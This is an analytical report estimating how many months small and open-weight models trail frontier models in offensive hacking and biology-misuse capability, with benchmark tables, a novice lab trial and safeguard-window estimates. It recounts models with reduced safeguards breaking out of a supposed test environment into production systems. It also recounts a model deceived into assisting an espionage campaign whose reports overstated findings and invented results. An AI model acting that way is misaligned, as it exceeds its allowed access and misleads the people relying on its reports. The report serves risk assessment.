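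The two estimates may differ partly because they count back from different dates. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August is mid-April, when Mythos Preview was new. Six to seven months before Barry's estimate in October is March or April. If Barry counted back from October, both estimates imply that GLM-5.3 had matched the same closed models, and Barry's lag is longer only because more time had passed without a better open-weight model.

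If he counted from the launch, GLM-5.3 would match the closed models of January or February. That seems too low. CAISI and AISI had both already placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, on their broadest sets of hacking tasks, and GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 in every hacking test that Z.ai, Anthropic and the Japanese institute reported. Epoch AI's index may weigh the tests differently and rank GLM-5.2 lower than the institutes did. GLM-5.3 also nearly matched Mythos Preview on finished exploits, which is further evidence for April.

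The lag on long attacks could still be the full seven months or more. Most of the evidence for a four-month lag comes from tasks with a single target, and GLM-5.3 solved three scenarios, far short of what the newest closed models achieve.

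## How models that run on a single machine perform in hacking tests

The open-weight models that come within months of the frontier in hacking all need a server. Researchers have tested far fewer models that an individual could run (roughly 40 billion parameters or fewer). These models do nearly as well as closed models on security questions, somewhat worse on single challenges, and much worse on attacks against networks. Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the small models available by late 2026.

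### Questions about security

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models the same set of security tasks, including 500 multiple-choice questions about cyber threats. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, scored 71.0 out of 100, while the best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 78.2. Phi-3.5-mini also scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which scored 69.8. Within the Llama family, however, scores rose with size, from 50.6 at 1 billion parameters to 58.4 at 3 billion and 60.6 at 8 billion.

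Small models can also make up for missing knowledge by reading. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the web pages that a sample of 100 questions was based on. The 3-billion-parameter Llama gained 27 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 22. The 1-billion-parameter Llama got worse, probably because it could not handle the extra text. A model therefore needs some minimum ability to benefit from reference text, but 3 billion parameters were enough here.

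A model can score high on security questions without being able to hack. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested both abilities in July 2025, in an earlier edition of the risk report by Liu and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly answered 83% of CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 security questions, but solved none of 40 hacking challenges.

It is less clear whether small models lag at judging code. In DefenderBench, models had to say whether a short function contained a flaw. Guessing would score about 50, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 49.6 and the best closed model scored 58.2, so the test barely separated good models from bad ones. Small models can recognise some isolated flaws inside a good harness. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) applies this approach to memory errors, using ordinary graphics cards.

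### Single challenges

The 40 hacking challenges come from Cybench, a collection of puzzles from professional competitions. Liu and colleagues gave each model one run per challenge, with at most 30 messages. They also built PACEBench, an attack benchmark with 15 scenarios that range from one vulnerable machine to a small network.

| Model | Total parameters | Security questions (CyberMetric) | Single challenges (Cybench) | Attack benchmark (PACEBench, out of 100) |
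|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 83.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 86.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 74.5% | 5.0% | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 88.2% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 88.4% | 17.5% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 88.8% | 2.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | over 670 billion | 94.6% | 25.0% | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | unpublished | 90.5% | 17.5% | 16.7 |
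| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | unpublished | 93.0% | 22.5% | 41.7 |

Qwen3-32B, which fits on a home graphics card, solved seven of the 40 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nine, a difference too small to mean much. Llama 3.1 405B, with more than twelve times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, solved one.

The differences between these models' scores came mostly from whether they had learned to reason step by step before acting. Qwen3-32B solved seven challenges with reasoning switched on and two with it switched off, using the same parameters. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba developed from Qwen2.5 by training it to reason, solved four, while the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved one. This training doesn't increase the memory a model needs, so small models can benefit from it as readily as large ones.

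The models solved mostly easy challenges, nearly all of which the fastest human team had solved in under 11 minutes. Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore have nearly tied because both struggled with the harder challenges. The limit of 30 messages probably kept both from solving more of them.

A single step of a real attack can be harder for small models than a hacking puzzle. One such step is privilege escalation, in which an intruder with an ordinary user account on a machine gains full control of it. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which the closed model GPT-4-turbo could do this automatically, while the open-weight Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, did poorly even with human guidance.

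In a newer test, dualuse.dev (2026), Qwen 3.6 35B outperformed the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter model, although it has about an eleventh of the parameters and fits on one RTX 5090. The author calls the test informal, so the result deserves little weight alone, but it agrees with Galea Curmi and Wilde's strong result for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8.

### A larger model for comparison

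Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion parameters, is far too large for a home graphics card, but its hacking results are a useful yardstick.

In its November 2026 technical report, Reflection AI describes running Beam and other open-weight models on 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular. Forty tested one skill each, and ten were long scenarios from Irregular's CyScenarioBench. A model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges but did not solve the single expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50.

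Beam's profile is odd because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Refusals might explain it. Reflection AI trained Beam to decline some hacking requests, and a refusal counts as a failure because a model must give the exact hidden text to score.

In a separate assessment by Irregular, Beam's average success rate on individual tasks was between 43% and 60%, depending on the category, and it completed no long scenario. This is only weak evidence that a smaller model, one that fits on a home graphics card, would also fail at long scenarios, because Reflection AI kept exploit code and other operational hacking material out of Beam's training data and had not tuned its harness for security work. A small model whose developer made the opposite choices could do better.

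### Attacks on networks

DefenderBench includes a simulated network of 12 machines linked in a regular chain. The model reads a text description of what it has discovered and chooses among three types of command, for up to 100 steps. Its score is the share of machines it controls at the end, averaged over five runs.

The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5-mini each scored 8.33%, or one machine in 12, which means they generally took over no new machines. A program that picked actions at random scored 19.44%. The small models may have done worse because they kept repeating commands that had failed, while the random program tried others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.61% and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 77.78%. Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Claude took over the whole chain of machines every time.

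In these results, scores rise steeply with model size. But DefenderBench tested no open-weight model between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which leaves out the best models for a home graphics card, at 20 to 40 billion. The game's format may also have lowered the scores of some capable models. OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed reasoning model, took over only two of the 12 machines.

The Shanghai benchmark fills part of that gap. Nine of its 15 scenarios involve one machine with a publicly known flaw, three involve several machines, one requires a chain of break-ins, and two require getting past a firewall. A model passes a scenario if any of five attempts succeeds, so it can pass despite failing most of the time. Even so, most open-weight models scored below 10 out of 100. Qwen3-32B scored 10.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7.

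The small model Qwen3-32B trailed Claude by much more on the attack benchmark than on security questions or single challenges. Claude's odds of success were 1.7 times Qwen3-32B's on the questions and 1.4 times on the challenges, but more than six times on the attack benchmark, if one treats that benchmark's score as a success rate.

Size does not clearly explain the disadvantage. DeepSeek R1 has about twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but scored only 3.3 points higher, and Llama 3.1 405B scored zero. Every closed model in the test beat every open-weight one. In mid-2025, the main divide in performance on network attacks was therefore between closed and open-weight models, and small open-weight models did about as badly as most large ones.

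Other details suggest that planning is the weak spot. No model finished the chain of break-ins. Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 got into the first part of the network but stalled when they had to use that access to reach the next part. Models also did worse when Liu and colleagues added machines with no known flaw, because they wasted effort on them or failed to pick out the vulnerable one. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) enlarged the benchmark to 32 challenges and again included Qwen3-32B. Models still did much worse when there was more than one machine, and none of the seven got past a firewall.

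Qwen3-32B might have done worse on a home computer. Liu and colleagues ran most of their open-weight models on a server with eight data-centre graphics cards. Epoch AI calculates that an RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights has room for roughly 15,000 tokens of history. The attack scenarios allow 150 steps, which would produce 30,000 tokens at only 200 tokens a step. A home user would have to shrink the cache or have the model summarise its earlier work, and either could lose details the model needs later.

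### A small model as attacker and defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent small model in both roles. The model, alias2-mini, specialises in security and is meant to run on an organisation's own equipment, including embedded devices. This suggests, but does not establish, that it has fewer than 40 billion parameters. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which has an interest in such models being seen as useful.

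As an attacker, alias2-mini did very badly. The MHBench suite hides 164 flags across eight simulated networks of 2 to 30 machines and allows an hour for each network. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 flags and alias2-mini captured none. On Dante, a training network of 15 machines, alias2-mini captured 1 of 27 flags in nearly eight hours. Opus 4.6 captured 14 in about the same time, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, captured 8 in its best run. Connection failures cut short many of the Opus 4.5 runs, but alias2-mini's lasted almost the full time, so an early breakdown is unlikely to explain its low score.

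The same model defended about as well as Opus 4.6 on MHBench. The researchers set Opus 4.6 to attack two of the networks, with either alias2-mini or another copy of Opus 4.6 defending:

| Network and defence | Flags taken, no defender | Flags taken, alias2-mini defending | Flags taken, Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
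| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The alias2-mini defender also finished its first round of protective changes faster, in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus 4.6.

The equal scores are less impressive than they look because, on the 30-machine network, both defenders made every server unreachable by blocking incoming connections. In a real company this would presumably shut out customers and staff too, which the flag count doesn't measure.

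The two models performed differently when defending a more realistic enterprise network of about 20 machines, where they had the administrators' passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 cut the number of captured machines by 45%. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster but failed to replace the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker then captured 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. On a second realistic network, a military intelligence scenario, the two models did equally well, but much of the protection was already in place before either started.

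This pattern fits the compounding-error argument. A small model can protect a known machine, which is a short job with a familiar checklist, but an attack is a long job. The enterprise defence also required judgement over a longer period, and alias2-mini failed at it despite its specialisation in security. This is a reason to doubt that training on security knowledge alone turns a small model into a capable attacker.

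### Estimating the lag at each level

The lag on security questions is probably a few months at most. On SecBench, another question set that Liu and colleagues used, Qwen3-32B tied with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model also released in April 2025. Most models scored around 90%, so the two could tie and still differ in rare knowledge, as models can in biology.

The table gives one rough measurement of the lag on single challenges. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 17.5% of Cybench, and Qwen3-32B matched that score on its release in late April 2025, about five months later. Earlier closed models that Liu and colleagues did not test might have reached the score first, so the true lag could be longer. One extra solved challenge would also change which model Qwen3-32B matched. A lag of five months or somewhat more is consistent with the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for small models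 in general, and gives no sign that the ability to solve these challenges reaches small models more slowly than other skills do.

For attacks on networks, the evidence gives only a lower limit on how long small models take to catch up. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 16.7 on the Shanghai attack benchmark, and none of the open-weight models tested by 10 July 2025, nearly eight months later, had matched it. That comparison depends on a small number of tasks, because the nine single-machine scenarios carry 30 of the 100 points, or about 3.3 each, and Qwen3-32B was only about two such scenarios short of GPT-4o. The 31.7-point gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much more reliable, but no small model in the test closed it, so it doesn't show how long catching up takes.

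Small models may be about 9 to 18 months behind on whole attacks, though this is a rough guess. In mid-2026, larger open-weight models were about seven months behind on whole attacks and four to five on short tasks, so the lag was roughly one and a half times as long. The guess applies that ratio to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months for small models. It assumes that the estimate still applies and that small models have the same ratio as large ones. The alias2-mini results suggest that their ratio may be higher.

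Tests of newer models could narrow this range considerably. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, two Gemma 3 models and gpt-oss-20b as suited to consumer hardware. Of these, Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B. Running Qwen 3.8 27B on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", within the memory limits of a single graphics card, would show whether its skill at finding flaws extends to carrying out a whole attack.

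## What test scores say about harm people could actually do

A small model may reach a frontier model's score a year late, but the danger could arrive sooner or later than that. Scores show what a model does on a prepared task, whereas harm requires someone to use the model on living cells or on another person's network. People usually need time to achieve anything new with a model, so:

lag in danger = lag in scores + (delay in using the small model − delay in using the frontier model)

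The delay between a model reaching a given test score and people being able to do harm with it could be longer for small models, because developers often tune them to tests and their scores can overstate their ability. It could also be shorter, because people will already have practised on earlier models and built tools for them. Two studies of novices measure this delay for biology. For hacking, the evidence comes from a few real attacks.

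### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this kind, in Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked through 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

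The tasks resemble parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus used in the trial cannot replicate by itself. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

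| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With two more successes, the group with models would have come out ahead on the main outcome. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

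A later analysis pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. It estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have no effect or even make success less likely, but they are unlikely to make it more than 2.6 times as likely. The analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

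Other results also point to a modest benefit. The group with models finished the cell task about six days earlier, and more of its members reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except the last step of assembling DNA.

### Larger gains on a screen

Novices gained much more from models in the study of computer-based biology tasks by Zhang and colleagues. The ten participants without a science background worked on some tasks with models and on others without, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the pathogen test, the scores were 41.3% with models and 10.4% without.

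The laboratory trial was small, but large enough to detect a gain of that size. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, or 17 people out of 77, but only four succeeded. The upper end of the 95% interval for the trial's main result is 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. On a written test, a novice who copies a correct answer gets credit. Even so, novices with models scored only 25.3% on the molecular biology test, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. In a laboratory, someone has to understand the answer, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong, sometimes days later. All the core tasks also had to succeed together.

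One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks fits this explanation. On a long virology design problem, the group without models scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, which is no real difference. But the comparison is poor because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper and accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Neither study tested small models. Hong and colleagues blocked every model except those from the three companies, and the models Zhang and colleagues name are also closed.

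### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Whether small models would help less depends partly on why the laboratory novices gained so little. If the models gave them bad advice, better models would help more, and small models' lag in test scores would matter. The lag would matter little if the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, since a better model would then have made little difference.

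Hong and colleagues found signs of both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows technique better than text does. The models also often gave wrong advice about which DNA to use, and novices couldn't tell it was wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the second explanation by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which starts with choosing the right pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them, neither of which needs manual skill. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

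By the new count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had an unworkable plan. Only 29 people had a workable plan for their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate of the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% by the original count.

If all 60 had received a correct plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory. It still suggests that the quality of the advice was a large part of the problem.

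Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) finds that current frontier models can do many of the separate operations involved in planning this kind of work but don't reliably combine them into a complete plan. The two findings are compatible, since choosing the right pieces is only one part of a plan.

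The failed plans in *BenchBench-Cloning* usually look complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistakes. This is a problem for a novice using any model, and a bigger problem with a small model if it makes more such mistakes. However, GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper mid-range closed model, performed about as well as the most expensive systems, so a model's place in its developer's range may not matter much here.

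### What the biology tests leave out

In June 2025, before the trial started, Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. They argue that a low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much, but that a high score is ambiguous, because the tests leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face.

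The most important thing the tests leave out is hands-on skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A multiple-choice question can test whether someone knows why an experiment failed, but not whether they can keep cells alive for weeks. The tests also barely cover access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

Ho and Berg don't conclude that the risk is small. They point out that virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They thought Anthropic was right to introduce stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 even though the tests could not prove that the model was dangerous.

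By their argument, a small model that scores below a frontier model probably can't yet give as much help. Once it matches that score, it may still be less useful, so scores alone can't show when the lag has ended. The lag is even harder to judge when developers publish no results. Ho and Berg found no public information about biology risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the last three are known for open-weight models.

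Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that basic laboratory skills take days to months to learn, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected. But fewer than one in five completed either of the other two core tasks. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right, many failures on the DNA task came from poor planning, which a better model could fix. They did not report a similar count for producing the virus.

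### Experts may gain more than novices

Trials with novices could also miss the people models help most. Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained person can spot a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and fit good advice into work they already understand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts may use models to work in neighbouring fields. Someone who can run a laboratory but doesn't know one specialised procedure needs much less help than a beginner.

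In the trial, people with somewhat more biology experience did not gain measurably more from models on the cell task. This hardly bears on the question, because the study excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques.

A small model might help an expert more or less than it helps a novice. Experts are more likely to catch its mistakes, so an unreliable model is more useful to them. But they already know what the textbooks contain and often need help with rare facts, which small models are worst at storing. If the second effect is stronger, the lag in danger would be longer for experts than for novices. No trial described here tests this. In a personal account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors argues that researchers should start piloting studies of experts now, because recruiting experts and defining success for original research will be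 harder.

### What the trial implies for later small models

The trial used frontier models from mid-2025. Epoch AI's general estimate is that small models reach the frontier's scores 6 to 12 months later. If that still holds, a home computer in late 2026 can run a model that scores about as well on exam-style tests as the ones the participants used. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much such a model would help a novice in a laboratory. The best estimate is a modest gain per task, probably no more than 2.6 times.

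Having the filters switched off makes the comparison better, because someone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Other differences could push the effect either way:

- Small models recall fewer rare facts than closed models with similar general scores, so their advice may be worse. A search tool would reduce this disadvantage, and the participants had the internet too.
- Small open-weight models may be worse at interpreting pictures of an experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and GPT models did better than open models on staining and imaging tasks, possibly because they reason better about images. In the laboratory trial, though, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells.
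- People have had another year to learn how to use these models. In 2025, participants who used them more were not more successful on the cell task, so practice alone may not help much.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by a few months, so a trial on a closed model can give early warning about open ones. One proposal from METR is to run trials about twice a year and strengthen a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem, with the caveat that this works only for releases a company can reverse. A developer can't recall published weights, so for an open-weight model the evidence has to exist before release. A trial of the closed model that first reached the same level could provide it, if the researchers finish within those few months. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and its results appeared six months after the last session.

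### Cyber ranges and defended networks

Unlike in biology tests, a model in a cyber range carries out the whole task itself, but the network is undefended and has a planned route to the goal. How far a model gets on average is therefore a better measure of its ability to follow a long chain of steps than of its chance of success against a company that is watching for attacks.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the British National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65, but the attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

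Defenders change how much a gap in reliability matters. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until the model succeeds or the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt raises the alarm with probability a, the chance of eventual success is:

s ÷ (s + a × (1 − s))

With no defenders, no failure raises the alarm, so a is zero and any model with some chance of success eventually gets in. If half of failures raise the alarm, a model that succeeds six times in ten, as Claude Mythos Preview did on "The Last Ones", gets in 75% of the time. A model that succeeds once in ten, as Kimi K3 did, gets in 18% of the time. The lag to equal reliability therefore matters most for well-defended targets.

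Active defence can also stop a strong attacker completely. On a 30-machine network, the small model alias2-mini kept Claude Opus 4.6 from capturing any flags, but only by making the servers unreachable.

Tests can also overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones for an attacker. AISI thinks its untuned set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, and its tests leave out the filters and bans that criminals face when using closed models. A criminal may therefore find an open-weight model more useful than a closed one, even if it is four months behind on AISI's tests.

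The skills that cyber ranges measure carry over to real systems, at least for frontier models. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's most capable models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, but the models still had the skills to break in.

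### A documented attack campaign

Criminals and spies have also used models in real attacks, though the best evidence is about a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and got the model to cooperate by describing the work as defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators made a few key decisions and had to check the model's work, because its reports overstated findings and sometimes included made-up results.

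The campaign relied mostly on simple, widely available tools. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI-assisted campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. These attacks take far less skill than writing a new browser exploit, and open-weight models are probably already capable of them. On AISI's range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months after it detected the campaign. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so by this measure a downloadable model could have supported a similar campaign within about nine months of the detection. But GLM-5.2 needs a server, and the small models that researchers have tested did far worse on networks.

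It is hard to tell from public reports whether attackers have made that switch. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the operators used its service. When an attacker runs a model on a private machine, no developer is watching, and investigators must rely on traces on the victim's network or on seized equipment. They can't always tell from the commands which model wrote them. Published cases will therefore tend to over-represent closed models, and a low count of known attacks using open-weight models would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

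### Evidence that would show whether the lag matters

The most direct test for biology would be to repeat the laboratory trial, giving one group only the internet, another a small open-weight model and a third a frontier model. If the frontier group did clearly better than the small-model group, small models' lag in scores would correspond to a lag in what novices can do with them. If those two groups did equally well, either small models would already be good enough for these tasks or neither model would help.

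Such a trial would need about 200 people in each group, or 600 in total, to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% success rate from a 10% one. The 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million, had a quarter as many. METR's author says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are there, but adding hundreds of participants would not be easy.

 

A cheaper test could reuse the conversations that Rodriguez and colleagues studied. Researchers could put the novices' original questions to a 27-billion-parameter model and a frontier model, and count how often each recommends a plan that would work. Rodriguez and colleagues have already compared the advice of models from 2025 and 2026, so adding small models should be simple. The test would show whether small models give worse advice, but not whether novices could act on better advice.

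Tests that resemble ordinary laboratory work would help too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because real laboratory results are often ambiguous or contradictory, unlike the charts scientists select for their papers. Running these tasks on models of different sizes from one developer would show whether size affects how well a model interprets such results.

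Even a clear gain for novices would not translate directly into attacks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 experts and skilled forecasters. They had expected 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. After learning the real result, they considered a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They judged that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because skill is only one of several obstacles. They expected a much smaller change if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, with about 7% of the group with models succeeding.

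For hacking, the equivalent evidence would come from testing a closed model, a large open-weight model and a small model with the same attack software on cyber ranges with active defenders. Researchers would need to record how far each model gets and how often the defenders detect it. Incident reports that name the model and its size, where investigators can establish them, would show how long attackers take to move from closed models to downloadable ones.

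## How long safeguards on frontier models alone buy time

Safeguards on closed frontier models hold back a dangerous ability only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Defenders' time to prepare runs out in two stages. The open-weight window ends when anyone who can rent a server can run such a model outside its developer's control. The single-machine window ends when such a model fits on a home graphics card, so its user no longer needs a hosting company that might notice misuse.

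Defenders can't use the whole window, because they first have to hear of the ability and have some way to act on it:

usable window = lag − time until defenders know and can act

The safeguards also have to hold for the whole lag, and they may not. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although Anthropic had limited it to vetted partners. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign lied to a closed model about what they were doing. The windows calculated below are therefore the longest delays that safeguards could have provided.

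### Whole attacks and finished exploits

Kimi K3 completed AISI's range "The Last Ones" once. Measured by first success on that range, the open-weight window was 111 days, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to the publication of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. The window was arguably eleven days shorter, because Moonshot AI began offering the model through its own service on 16 July, with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting attacks when UK AISI / CAISI tested it.

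The window is longer if it lasts until an open-weight model is as reliable as Mythos Preview, because a model that reliable would do as badly as Kimi K3 did in fewer than one such test in 500. If GLM-5.2's lag of a little under seven months on the same range also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it in early November 2026. GLM-5.3 is the natural candidate for that match, but its published results come mostly from other tests.

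Kimi K3 had completed no exploits, but GLM-5.3, the first downloadable model to complete any, nearly matched Mythos Preview on Chrome exploits. GLM-5.3 became downloadable on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Ability | First closed model | First open-weight success | Equal reliability in an open-weight model | Single machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Kimi K3, after 111 days | not yet shown | not yet shown |
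| Finished exploits for Chrome | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, after 143 days | GLM-5.3, nearly, after 143 days | not yet shown |

Nobody has shown dangerous biology knowledge or autonomous hacking in a model that fits on a home graphics card. A rough estimate is that small models trail frontier models by 9 to 18 months on whole attacks, so safeguards on frontier models alone would stop buying time between January and October 2027. That may be too early, because Osman expected a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on an RTX 5090 only in late 2027, and GLM-5.2 is much less capable than Mythos Preview.

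The definition also draws too sharp a line between a server and a single machine. *GLM-5.3*, a page on the German site KIberblick, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for running the model. That is about seven times what an RTX 5090 holds, but a large workstation could have it. Fitting the model into that space means storing each parameter in a little over two bits, which probably removes some of the skill that Anthropic measured. A wealthy or well-organised attacker could thus run something like GLM-5.3 in private well before a hobbyist can.

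### What a lag means in task length

Months are a poor measure of how much weaker an open-weight model is. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens, as Help Net Security reports. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. If open-weight models are a fixed number of months behind:

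ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of four months, the best closed model can finish tasks 2^(4 ÷ 4.7), or about 1.8, times as long as the best open-weight model can. With a lag of seven months, the ratio is about 2.8. So when the best closed model reliably finishes work that takes a specialist four hours, the best open-weight model reliably finishes work that takes a specialist about one and a half to two and a quarter hours.

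The table shows how the ratio changes with the speed of progress. The two faster rates are illustrations, because AISI has published no newer estimate. It says only that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend, and that this might be a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

| Time for task length to double | Ratio at a 4-month lag | Ratio at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
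| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 months | 4.0 | 11.3 |

If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind the frontier, faster progress widens the gap in ability, which an observer could mistake for good news. Each level of ability still reaches open-weight models after the same delay, and defenders have more new abilities to prepare for in that time.

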